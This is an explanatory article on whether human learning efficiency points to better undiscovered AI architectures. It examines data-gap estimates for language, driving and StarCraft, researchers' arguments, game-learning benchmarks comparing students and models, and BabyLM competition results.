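# The brain's learning efficiency as evidence for undiscovered AI architectures

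## What does the argument from the brain claim?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. The best-known networks today are large language models, which learn from trillions of words of text. A person learns a first language from between a thousandth and a millionth as many words, learns to drive in a few dozen hours, and does both with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. Some AI researchers take this contrast as evidence that there are much better ways to build a learning machine that nobody has found yet. Others think the contrast has more ordinary causes, such as the brain's size, what evolution built into it, or what children see and touch.

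### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each signal it receives by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. The connection strengths are adjustable numbers called parameters, and people often compare them loosely to the synapses that join neurons in a brain. The parameters are random before training, so the network's output is meaningless.

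To train a language model, engineers first split text into tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average. The network receives a passage and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.2 gives about 1.6. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to compute how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. These steps are repeated on more text, for trillions of tokens.

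This long first stage is called pretraining. Developers then adapt the model to particular kinds of work, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes successful attempts more likely.

Five ingredients of this process can vary more or less separately, and a brain has some counterpart of each.

| Ingredient | In a language model | In a brain |
|---|---|---|
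| Architecture: the fixed structure of units, connections and signal flow | The transformer, a stack of layers in which the processing of each token can draw on earlier tokens | The cortex, a folded sheet of neurons in layers, with loops to deeper regions |
| Learning rule: the procedure that changes connection strengths in response to experience | Gradient descent with backpropagation | Strengthening of a synapse when the neurons on both sides fire close together (the full rule is unknown) |
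| Objective: the quantity that learning tries to improve | Accuracy in predicting the next token | Relief from hunger or pain |
| Data: what the learner takes in | Web pages, books and computer code | The speech a child hears, and whatever the child sees and touches |
| Prior: what the learner brings to a task before seeing its data | For a new task after pretraining, the pretrained parameters | For a first driving lesson, some sixteen years of watching things move |

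It isn't obvious that a brain can be divided this way. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) hypothesised that it can, and that the brain optimises cost functions (another word for objectives), which differ between brain regions and change as a child develops. Most of the debate about learning efficiency assumes some such division.

"Efficiency" can also refer to two different measures. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance, and compute efficiency is how few arithmetic operations it needs. A learner that processed each experience a thousand times before taking in the next might have very high sample efficiency but poor compute efficiency.

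### The argument in five steps

With these terms the argument from the brain goes as follows.

1. People reach a given level of competence with far less data, and far less energy, than AI models need.
2. The brain is a physical system, and it gets there by running some learning procedure.
3. So a learning procedure far more efficient than today's exists.
4. What makes that procedure efficient is mainly its architecture.
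5. Researchers can discover that architecture and run it on hardware they can build.

Albert Gu, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, makes only the existence claim. In *More learning, less data*, he writes that human learning shows that there is "a learning algorithm, objective function, architecture, or a combination thereof" that learns from less data than current models need. This careful wording still assumes slightly too much, because it leaves out the prior and the data. If children did well only because they start with more innate knowledge, or because their experience is better training data than web text, then a more efficient learner would exist, but its algorithm, objective and architecture might be ordinary.

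Two networks with the same architecture, learning rule and objective can need very different amounts of data to learn to drive. If engineers first train one of them on years of street video, it might then need, say, a thousandth of the driving data that the other needs. An observer who counted only the driving data would be right to conclude that a far more sample-efficient learner exists, but might also wrongly conclude that it has a better architecture.

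Something similar happens within a single language model. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model that took trillions of tokens to train will often learn a new notation from one example in its prompt. The architecture is the same in both cases, and the large difference in sample efficiency comes entirely from what the model had already learned.

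The brain's size could also mislead an observer. Larger networks generally need less data to reach a given loss, and the brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses, more than any current model has parameters. Part of what looks like a better design may therefore be a familiar kind of design at a size nobody has built. The brain's 20-watt power use is the weakest evidence about architecture. Two machines made of different materials can run the same procedure and draw very different amounts of power, so the brain's low power use could come from the physical properties of neurons rather than from how they learn.

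The remaining step makes two claims: that people can find the brain's learning procedure, and that they can run it on computers. The existence of brains doesn't tell us when people will find it. Neuroscientists have studied brains for well over a century and still don't know the learning rule. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gives a decent argument for the second claim. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), he distinguishes simulating neurons from carrying out the procedure that the neurons carry out. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it takes vastly longer if it does so by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Likewise, some thirty neurons might form a loop that produces a steady rhythm, and a programmer who understood the loop could replace all of them with one line of code for a sine wave. Ordinary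 chips should run the brain's learning procedure comfortably if it can be simplified in this way, but they may not if much of its power depends on biological detail that can't be simplified. Byrnes assumes that the procedure can be simplified.

### Who defends which steps

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, defends the existence claim at length. He treats sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence and doubts that AI companies have improved it much in recent years. What they have done, on his account, is widen and improve the data. They pay human experts in one narrow trade after another to write sample answers and marking schemes, and they spend computing power on generating attempts and keeping the good ones. As a sign of this he mentions how quickly laggards catch up: openly released models trail the best closed ones by about four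 months. Rivals can harvest data by querying a public model, he reasons, but they can't harvest training tricks that way, so data must be what drives progress. (Engineers who change employers take tricks with them, which makes this a fairly weak sign.)

Patel then argues against three ordinary explanations for the brain's efficiency: evolution, the senses and size. He thinks evolution can't have done the brain's pretraining because the genome is far too small to hold a trained network's parameters. Even after pretraining, a model needs masses of expert examples for each new skill, whereas an educated person can learn another programming language without them. The senses don't explain the efficiency either, he argues, because people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. His argument about size uses a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's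 error from its number of parameters and amount of data. By his reading of one such formula, even unlimited parameters would cut the data requirement only about tenfold, while he puts the human advantage at a factor of thousands to millions. He concludes that people are on a different scaling curve altogether.

A different curve could come from any of several ingredients, though, not only architecture. Patel himself suggests in passing that evolution found the right loss functions and hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each training step). The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone had told him something similar in an interview, that evolution may have built much of its complexity into loss functions, with different ones for different brain areas that come into play at different stages of development. Someone who holds this view can accept that a far better learner exists and still deny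 that its advantage comes mainly from architecture.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in conversation with Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people do, a difference that token counts miss. In that conversation, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thought current models resemble the first, only more so. He added that a fifteen-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply. This makes "a given level of competence" hard to define. If a person and a model get the same score but the person's skill carries over to more situations, comparing the data behind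 the two scores will understate the gap.

Byrnes expects a bigger departure from current practice than a new architecture. His 2021 post explores what would follow if human intelligence had a "secret sauce", a learning algorithm fundamentally unlike deep neural networks that people could understand but nobody yet does. His example of how different it might be is probabilistic program inference, in which a learner searches for small programs that would explain its observations. He says he doesn't exactly believe these assumptions, but under them he finds it plausible that industrial-scale training would follow within ten years of the discovery.

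The LessWrong essay presents Byrnes as inferring from the data gap that undiscovered algorithms exist, and he objected to this in the comments. He does think the brain is much more sample-efficient than existing networks, but his main reason for expecting powerful AI to need little computation is an estimate of how much computing the brain does. From that estimate he concludes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, that a retail gaming processor would probably be enough.

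Byrnes also rejects the comparison between a teenager's thirty hours of driving and a robotaxi company's enormous logs, since the teenager has a whole childhood to draw on. He instead imagines giving any known general-purpose learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by 30 hours of driving practice. He argues that no existing algorithm could then drive like a person. If one could, he says, somebody would have done this already, because it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

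The essayist disagreed, estimating a roughly 60 per cent chance that a hugely enlarged version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving. EfficientZero V2 is a program that plans its moves with a world model, a learned simulator of its surroundings. The enlarged version would need over a thousand times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla. The two therefore disagree about whether such a learner is missing because nobody knows the algorithm or because nobody can fit it in a car. Neither has a result to support their position. Byrnes concedes that one could coherently explain the brain's sample efficiency by likening it to a language model with 100 trillion parameters. He rejects this explanation because brains keep learning throughout life and plan with internal models, and because the small circuits of the cortex look nothing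 like transformer layers.

Yarrow Bouchard uses much the same gap to argue about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think, plan and learn as competently as a person, could arrive. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Bouchard, 2025) lists six problems that stand between current systems and AGI: data efficiency, hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, generalisation and reliability. Bouchard claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. Bouchard argues that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years because nobody can schedule basic science, and thinks guessing beyond that is hopeless.

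The claim of "no progress" is hard to defend. One commenter pointed to ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a couple of examples, on which OpenAI's o3 model had matched human performance. Bouchard was excited by that result at first, but less so after reading the details, which included 1,024 attempts per puzzle. The larger point about when AGI will arrive doesn't depend on this. Byrnes rightly considers Bouchard's reading of the gap very compatible with his own, since both think current algorithms lack something fundamental. Someone who believes that will expect AGI late if the missing piece looks hard to find, and perhaps suddenly if it looks like one good idea. The brain's efficiency doesn't help to choose between these expectations.

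*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* rejects the premise that Byrnes and Bouchard share. It argues that the gap consists of several factors whose weights vary between comparisons, and that most of it disappears once the comparisons are fair. People bring evolved and learned priors to a task, while the network often starts from random numbers. Companies also had little reason to use text efficiently while it was plentiful. The essayist grants that real algorithmic improvements remain, and singles out planning with a world model, which brains probably do and language-model training mostly lacks. But the known methods for learning more from each example tend to require more computation. On this view, a sample-efficient successor to today's models is likely to need more computing power than they do, which is close to the opposite of what Byrnes expects.

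The independent writer Gwern Branwen, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, uses the term "architecture magic" for the idea that biological neurons embody some near-perfect design. He thinks the idea was highly plausible until recently, but he gives three arguments against it. First, in the long search for the brain's learning rule, every biologically realistic candidate has done worse than backpropagation or at best about as well. Second, human brains look like scaled-up primate brains, with no sign of a special mutation that sets them apart. Third, quite different artificial architectures improve with scale at similar rates, which would be odd if the big gains came from architecture.

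These points are better evidence that discovery would be difficult than that there is nothing to discover. Researchers designed those candidate rules to respect the limits of living tissue, such as the restriction that a synapse can use only local information, so their poor record is little evidence against rules that nobody has thought of. Branwen also mentions that bird brains get more out of their size and energy than primate brains do. He uses this to argue that human brains are not uniquely well tuned, but it is equally evidence that one neural design can be much better than another, at least in compactness and power use.

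Branwen also doubts the rival explanations. He argues that sensory input is mostly redundant, and that the theory that children learn fast by choosing what to learn doesn't fit well with their habit of watching the same video hundreds of times. He finds that in controlled comparisons, networks learn from small data roughly as well as people do, so he treats the size of the overall gap as an anomaly that still needs explaining. His own candidate explanation is very large networks that learn in unusually big steps from small datasets.

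### A product of factors

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the developmental psychologist Frank (2023) gives three compatible explanations for children's learning efficiency. First, evolution may have shaped the mind before it encounters any data, either by supplying core knowledge of objects, agents and events or by constraining how it learns. Second, children learn words in connection with things they can see, hear and handle. Third, much of the language children get comes from conversations they take part in, often with adults who simplify their speech. Frank also cautions that some of the apparent gap may come from the tests, because researchers tend to give models complex reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of support.

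Nothing on this list excludes the brain's size or the way it practises, and a natural way to put all the candidates together is to treat the gap as a product:

$$\text{gap} = f_{\text{prior}} \times f_{\text{data}} \times f_{\text{objective, practice}} \times f_{\text{size}} \times f_{\text{architecture, learning rule}}$$

The gap is the amount of data an AI model needs divided by the amount a person needs for the same performance. The factor for each ingredient, such as the prior or the data, is how many times less data the model would need if engineers replaced its version of that ingredient with the human one. "Practice" covers what a learner does with its experience, such as replaying it or choosing what to try next. If, for illustration, the gap were 100,000, and the prior accounted for a factor of 100, the data for 10 and size for another 10, then objective, practice, architecture and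 learning rule together would have to account for only the remaining 10. The argument from the brain is then a claim about the size of the factor for architecture and learning rule, and every ordinary explanation that holds up makes that factor smaller.

The factors interact, so the measured effect of each depends on which is changed first. Suppose a network needs a million examples. Either a human-like prior or a human-like architecture alone would reduce that to 100,000, but together they would reduce it to 1,000, because the new architecture can exploit the prior in a way that the old one couldn't. A researcher who changes the architecture first will correctly measure its effect as a factor of 10, while one who changes the prior first will correctly measure the architecture's effect as a factor of 100. Frank similarly worries that when experiments give every architecture the same child-sized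 body of text, even the best architecture might fail without the right kind of data, such as coherent conversation about the here and now.

The division is also partly a matter of labeling. If a baby is born with connections that make it easy to keep track of objects, those connections are both architecture and a prior supplied by evolution. An inborn taste for novelty is an objective that also came from evolution. What counts as "data" depends on what one cares about. Byrnes imagines someone saying that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and similar games from 40 million games against itself, really needed only 100 games with an outside simulator to learn the rules, and simulated the rest internally. He answers that he would still care about the 40 million. Someone for whom real-world experience is scarce would care about the 100.

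Studying the brain hasn't yet settled the matter. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026), a paper on modelling altered states of consciousness, describes a large comparison in which networks with very different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations almost equally well. Designers can therefore build a network that closely matches the brain on that measure without learning which ingredient they got right.

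## How much less data do people need than AI models?

The answer depends on the skill, whose figures one uses, and when the counting starts. Language gives the clearest numbers because children and language models both take in words.

### Words

Estimates of how many words a child hears often come from BabyLM, a competition to train language models on roughly that much text. The organisers' paper, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), puts the figure at 2 to 7 million words a year, based on a study by Gilkerson and colleagues. That is 24 to 84 million words over 12 years. The estimate covers all the speech around the child, including what the child overhears. Speech addressed to children is only part of this, and its amount varies tenfold or more between cultures and social classes. Gilkerson's figures are for children under about four, so multiplying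 by 12 assumes that a ten-year-old hears no more than a toddler and doesn't read.

Patel's estimate is higher, at roughly 200 million words by adulthood. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, sixteen hours a day for eighteen years, or about 105,000 hours in total.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* lists how much text several openly released models were trained on: about 15 trillion tokens each for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so these totals range from about 11 to 30 trillion words. Dividing these word counts by the human figures gives the following ratios.

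| Words the person takes in | Ratio for 15 trillion tokens | Ratio for 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 24 million (age 12, low estimate) | 470,000 | 1,250,000 |
| 84 million (age 12, high estimate) | 130,000 | 360,000 |
| 200 million (adulthood, Patel) | 56,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 billion (a whole lifetime) | 11,000 | 30,000 |

Even without the last row, the ratio varies by a factor of more than 20 depending on the figures used. Most of that variation comes from different estimates of how much language a person takes in. Patel calls the gap close to a million-fold, but with his figure of 200 million words for a person, that requires a model trained on about 200 trillion tokens. This is five times the largest corpus on that list, though he thinks frontier models use tens to hundreds of trillions. Warstadt and colleagues gave a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 when Llama 2, trained on trillions of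 words, was a contemporary model. The LessWrong essay gives about 10,000 for a twelve-year-old who has heard 100 million words, though its own corpus figures imply at least 100,000.

In an interview with four leaders of Google's Gemini models, one of them gave a much lower number, saying that human learning is a thousand times more efficient than that of current language models. The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, an edited transcript, attributes the remark to Noam Shazeer, but the speaker may have been Jeff Dean. The speaker labels are unreliable, since the same joke about having twins is attributed to two different people. The speaker explained that a person might hear a billion words in a lifetime, while a model trains on trillions. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, hearing a billion words takes about 85 years. The ratio of a thousand therefore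 depends on counting a whole life instead of a childhood, and on taking "trillions" to mean one or two trillion. Dividing the corpora in the table by the same billion words gives a ratio of 11,000 to 30,000.

### Driving and StarCraft

Patel estimates that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 600 miles. According to the LessWrong essay, Waymo's robotaxis have driven about 200 million miles by themselves on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with the company's supervised self-driving software. That is about 330,000 times the teenager's distance for Waymo and 17 million times for Tesla.

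These ratios shrink if the teenager's childhood counts as preparation. Sixteen years of sixteen-hour days come to about 93,000 hours. At the same average speed, Waymo's mileage is about 6.7 million hours and Tesla's about 330 million, so the ratios fall to roughly 70 and 3,600. Patel also allows for childhood and still puts the gap at three to four orders of magnitude or more. Tesla's mileage supports his estimate, but Waymo's doesn't unless we add the billions of simulated miles on which the company also trains its software. Each billion adds about 360 to the ratio.

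Both mileages, however, record how far the cars have gone, and most of those miles came after the software could already drive, so neither is the size of a training set. The teenager has only just passed a test after 20 hours, and will drive for years before becoming as safe as an experienced driver. A fair comparison would need the number of miles after which Waymo's software first drove as well as a new licence-holder, which fleet mileage doesn't provide.

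The computer game StarCraft II offers an older comparison with better records. AlphaStar, a program DeepMind presented in 2019, reached Grandmaster, the game's top league. It first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games of about ten minutes each, or some 18 years of play. Copies of the program then played one another for 44 days. DeepMind didn't publish the total playing time, but the LessWrong essay calculates it from the technical details. Each of 12 training set-ups produced about 25,000 new game steps per second, and a step covered 0.369 seconds of play on average. Over 44 days, that comes to about 420 billion seconds, or 13,300 years.

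A person can become competitive at StarCraft II in well under a year. If that takes 2,000 hours of play, AlphaStar's human recordings contain about 80 times as much play, and its games against itself about 58,000 times as much. The first figure is the relevant one for how much human play the program had to see, and the second for how much play of any kind. The second figure combines 12 learners, each with about 1,100 years of play. AlphaStar also reached Grandmaster, a level far above "competitive" that most people never reach however long they play.

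### Unequal comparisons

A ratio of two learners' data only measures sample efficiency if both reach the same level of performance, and a language model and a twelve-year-old don't. The model can answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, and even a more efficient model would have had to read most of those facts to learn them. Suppose only one token in a hundred bears on anything an educated adult knows, and the other 99 contribute nothing to that knowledge. The ratio for Patel's adult would then be 560 instead of the table's 56,000. The real correction is probably smaller, because text about one subject also teaches a model grammar and reasoning that it uses in others.

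Another reason to distrust the ratios in the table is that they compare how much data each learner received, which can be far more than it needed to reach any particular level. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, trained on a little over 3 billion words, as Warstadt and colleagues mention. That is about 30 times their budget of 100 million words for a child. Llama 4 Scout's corpus is about 300,000 times that budget. If these ratios measured efficiency, language models would have become 10,000 times less efficient in seven years, which is absurd given how much more the later model can do. Companies chose to train on more text because they had plenty of it and it kept improving the model.

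People can also take in more words than they need. Patel points out that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are just as intelligent, so 200 million must be more than a person needs. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by training a model on as many words as a child takes in and testing what it has learned.

Comparisons can also understate the human advantage when people and models reach different levels of skill. Patel observes that people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, whereas AI models still can't handle complex, open-ended robot tasks after training on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations. The models haven't matched human skill, so we can't compute a ratio, and millions of hours is only a lower limit on the data current methods would need.

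The ratio depends as much on where the count starts as on where it ends. For Waymo, the driving ratio is 330,000 if the person's experience is counted from the first lesson, but 70 if it is counted from birth. Counting from birth isn't quite fair either, because it treats every waking hour of childhood as driving practice, including hours spent on arithmetic or watching television. The right figure must lie between the two, but nobody knows how much an hour of football should count relative to an hour of driving. Comparisons of language learning have a similar problem. Babies spend about a year learning about people and objects before they say anything, while a model has to learn what a dog is from the words around "dog".

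The size of the gap also depends on the unit of data. A word that a child hears comes with a face, a tone of voice and usually something to look at, so counting words leaves out most of what the child receives. Word counts also depend on whether repeated text counts again. The BabyLM rules let a model read the same text many times and count it once, which Warstadt and colleagues defend partly by citing evidence that people replay memories. The LessWrong essay notes that, for up to four readings, rereading a corpus lowers a model's error almost as much as reading the same amount of new text, so a developer could shrink the corpus by nearly a factor of four and lose little. In reinforcement learning, the unit could be a task or an attempt. Patel writes that a student tries a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has the model try each task hundreds or thousands of times.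 Counting attempts instead of tasks widens the gap by that factor.

### One more skill

Much of this trouble goes away if we start with an educated person and a pretrained model, and compare how much data each needs to learn one more thing. Patel thinks the person still needs far less. He claims that a model needs sample answers from at least hundreds of human experts to learn each new skill. Mercor and Surge, which recruit such experts for AI developers, advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic merger paperwork, and management consultants to draft market research. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he compares this to a student who needs decades of courses, hundreds of professors and millions of practice tasks to learn how to tidy up a document.

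But job advertisements show what companies buy, which can be more than a model needs, as with the training corpora. A company that sells one model to millions of customers can profitably pay a hundred more experts to make it slightly more reliable. Patel himself says that developers can afford to be wildly inefficient because they spread the cost over billions of sessions. To measure how many experts a model needs, someone would have to train the same model with a tenth of them and see how much worse it got. Still, it's hard to believe that an industry would spend billions of dollars a year on examples if a handful were enough.

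The reply to Patel relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. According to the LessWrong essay, a frontier model can learn a new notation from one example, use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once, and follow the conventions of a codebase within one session. An example in the prompt changes the signals that pass through the transformer's layers as it processes later tokens. By the final layers, those signals can encode a solution to the new task. Some researchers think this process approximates gradient descent carried out inside the signals, but others dispute it.

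So a pretrained model has a slow way to learn, which changes its parameters, and a fast one, which doesn't. Patel's experts provide data for the slow one. What the model learns the fast way is lost when the session ends, unless the text is stored and supplied again, whereas a person who learns a notation on Monday normally still knows it on Friday and may well have got better at using it. The fast way also works only for what fits in a prompt, which includes a notation but may not include an experienced merger lawyer's judgement. Neither side's examples therefore refute the other's. Also, a notation that is new to the user may resemble thousands that the model has already read.

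### The same new task for both

Several recent experiments give people and models the same task and count their attempts. The most useful is in *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which presents 20 text games whose hidden rules are new or contradict common sense, to keep both people and models from relying on prior knowledge. In one game, players get promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch but not for working hard. A player chooses from a list of actions, reads what happens, and gets a score at the end. The models got five attempts at each of 15 games and ten at each of the five hardest. Their parameters stayed fixed, so the models could learn from earlier attempts only through text they kept.

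Between 21 and 30 college students played each game through the same interface. The researchers rescaled the scores to combine the games, and identified the students with the highest peak scores in each game. The learning gain in the table is the average score over the last two or three attempts minus the average over the first two or three. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the models ran in OpenCode, a program that lets a model take notes and run calculations between moves.

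| Player | Peak score | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Top three students | 79.1 | 50.1 | 18.9 |
| Top five students | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

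Li and colleagues emphasise that the best students reached higher peak scores than any model, but the best student was picked from more than 20, separately for each game, while a model's score is an average over its trials. Three of the models in the table beat the top five students on peak score, and the average student must have peaked lower still, since the researchers chose those five for their peak scores. On this evidence, the best current models need about as many attempts as a good college student to learn an unfamiliar text game, nowhere near a thousand times as many.

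The models learned from experience and weren't just good at games. When the researchers wiped Opus 5's memory after each attempt, its scores fell slightly over the series, with a learning gain of −5.1. When they put the complete record of its earlier attempts in the prompt, the gain was 11.4. Learning this way takes a lot of computing, though. The model Kimi K3 processed about 560,000 tokens per attempt, equivalent to the words a person encounters in roughly 200 hours at Patel's rate.

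People and models also learned differently. In games that stayed the same from one attempt to the next, the top three students varied their moves more. After a disappointing attempt, these students set a new personal best on the next one 33 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the models. The models tended to repeat whatever had partly worked. In a gem-making game, Opus 5 failed several times, concluded that more valuable gems were impossible and went back to its known recipes. But the models did better where success required long sequences of steps or exact calculation. Some students also stopped testing one game's rules, perhaps because it was tedious.

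Some models had learned which actions worked without learning the rules behind them. When the researchers changed the characters and layouts between attempts but kept the rules, Claude Sonnet 5 improved less than half as fast per attempt, while Opus 5's rate of improvement fell by only about a seventh. The problem was worse in weaker models. A learner that has to start again whenever the characters and layouts change will need many more examples in practice than its score on a fixed game suggests.

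*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) also found weak exploration. In that study, 46 people each played 100 short games, and language models played a text version under the same instructions. Models that reasoned at length before answering matched or beat people at drawing conclusions from the evidence they had, but they were worse at deciding what evidence to collect. A machine can have that skill, though. *Language and Experience* (2025) tested a program that explicitly works out how much information each action would yield. Within ten lives per game, it solved all ten new games, while the median person solved nine. In a game that required trying out combinations of objects, a quarter of the people were about as efficient as the program, and 40 per cent got almost nowhere.

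Older tasks can make models seem better at learning than they are. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), language models beat people at the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players learn by trial and error which decks of cards pay best in the long run. Psychologists have used the task since the 1990s, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of it, including which decks to choose. Li and colleagues designed their games to avoid this problem.

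All of the language models in these experiments had already trained on enormous amounts of text, and most of the games were presented to them as text. They do worse when the lesson is a video. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) had people and an AI agent learn a game opening from the same tutorials and then take the same test. Both improved as they watched more videos, but people needed only a handful, and often a single good one, while the agent's accuracy stayed below theirs. The human group was small, and the researchers don't present its results as a reliable estimate of how people in general would do.

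## What can a language model learn from as many words as a child hears?

Every year since 2023, the BabyLM competition has tested how much a language model can learn from no more words than a child hears. Entrants may change the architecture, objective, choice of text and training method, but they can't exceed the word limit, so the competition is the most direct test yet of what a better design can do with a fixed amount of data.

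### The rules

The Strict track allows 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age twelve. The Strict-Small track allows 10 million, which Warstadt and colleagues equate with what a child hears in the first two to five years of life. The organisers supply a corpus for each track. In 2023, film subtitles made up 31 per cent of the larger corpus, and ordinary and simplified Wikipedia articles another 25 per cent. Transcripts of speech to children made up only 5 per cent, because fewer than 10 million words of them were available. A later version of the corpus raised that share to 29 per cent. But many of the words in these transcripts were spoken by the children, as Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon point out in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), a critical review of this research.

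In the first two years of the BabyLM Challenge, teams could train a model on the same text as many times as they liked. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) introduced a limit of ten passes in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. They thought it implausible that a child would hear the same text dozens or hundreds of times, and they had noticed that extra passes gave an advantage to teams with more computing power.

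### Testing grammar with pairs of sentences

The competition's main grammar test is BLiMP, which contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ in one grammatical detail, and only one of them is correct:

- Mary likes her bike.
- Mary like her bike.

To get the probability of a whole sentence, testers multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to each word in turn. The model gets the pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Some models learn to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, so testers hide each word in turn and combine the probabilities that the model assigns to the hidden words. Guessing would score 50 per cent with either method. The two sentences mean the same and share nearly all their words, so an unusual topic lowers both probabilities about equally.

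The human score comes from 20 paid volunteers, who each judged five pairs from every set. Individual volunteers agreed with the official answer about 89 per cent of the time, and their pooled judgements agreed 96 per cent of the time. The volunteers were adults, but Bazin and colleagues think the comparison is fair, citing evidence that children process sentences much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing some 50 million words.

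Some linguists object that people can tell whether a single sentence is grammatical, and that comparing two sentences is an easier task for models. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that BLiMP may not capture everything people know about grammar, but they believe high scores reflect real grammatical learning because linguists designed pairs of this kind to reveal it.

### The winners

The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, was a modified version of BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. It was based on LTG-BERT, a transformer that combined several refinements other researchers had published, including extra steps to keep signals within a steady range and a way of handling a word's content separately from its position. ELC-BERT changed how the layers connect. Each layer in an ordinary transformer receives the running total of the earlier layers' outputs, whereas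 each layer in ELC-BERT receives a weighted mixture of them, with weights learned during training.

ELC-BERT won both text tracks, so its design worked at both data sizes. With 100 million words it scored 85 per cent on BLiMP, ten points above the organisers' best baseline model. But it trained on that text more than 450 times, for a total of at least 45 billion words, which would take a person about 3,900 years at Patel's rate.

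GPT-BERT won the BabyLM Challenge in 2024. It kept LTG-BERT's basic structure but trained one network both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next word. A model normally predicts a hidden word at that word's own position, and a next word at the position before it. GPT-BERT predicts hidden words one position earlier too, which lets the same network train on both objectives. In *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), Hu, Mueller and colleagues give its BLiMP score as 86.1 per cent, 2.5 points below that of a single human judge.

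GPT-BERT's training data was different as well. Only a third of the text came from the BabyLM corpus. Another third was educational web pages, and the rest was Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style passages and stories written by a much larger language model that had itself been trained on vastly more than 100 million words. The word count was within the rules, but the result doesn't show what the same design would learn from ordinary speech.

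In 2025 the organisers split the prize between human-likeness and performance on language tasks. On the tasks, the Strict-Small winner used adaptive masking, which hides words more often if the model predicts them poorly. The Strict winner was a diffusion language model, which learns to restore text with anywhere from a few to nearly all of its words hidden. Both used GPT-BERT's architecture, so the main change was again to the training objective.

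Neither adaptive masking nor the diffusion model made much progress. Charpentier and colleagues averaged scores on tests of grammar, comprehension and knowledge. Adaptive masking scored 58.3, against 57.3 for the best GPT-BERT baseline. The diffusion model scored 58.4, but GPT-BERT scored 63.0 when trained on the same number of words. No entry in the Strict track beat the baselines.

The table gives BLiMP scores for the winners of the two text tracks, the baselines, two models trained on far more text, and people. The organisers changed their testing software between editions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

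| Learner | Words of text | Passes over the text | BLiMP score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline, 2023 | 10 million | 20 | 63 |
| Best baseline, 2023 | 100 million | 20 | 75 |
| ELC-BERT (2023) | 10 million | over 2,000 | 80 |
| ELC-BERT (2023) | 100 million | over 450 | 85 |
| GPT-BERT (2024) | 100 million | no limit | 86 |
| GPT-2 baseline, 2025 | 10 million | 10 | 66 |
| GPT-2 baseline, 2025 | 100 million | 10 | 75 |
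| Adaptive masking (2025) | 10 million | up to 10 | 71 |
| Diffusion model (2025) | 100 million | up to 10 | 77 |
| RoBERTa | about 30 billion | – | 87 |
| Llama 2 | about 1.5 trillion | – | 84 |
| One person | – | – | 89 |
| People's pooled judgement | – | – | 96 |

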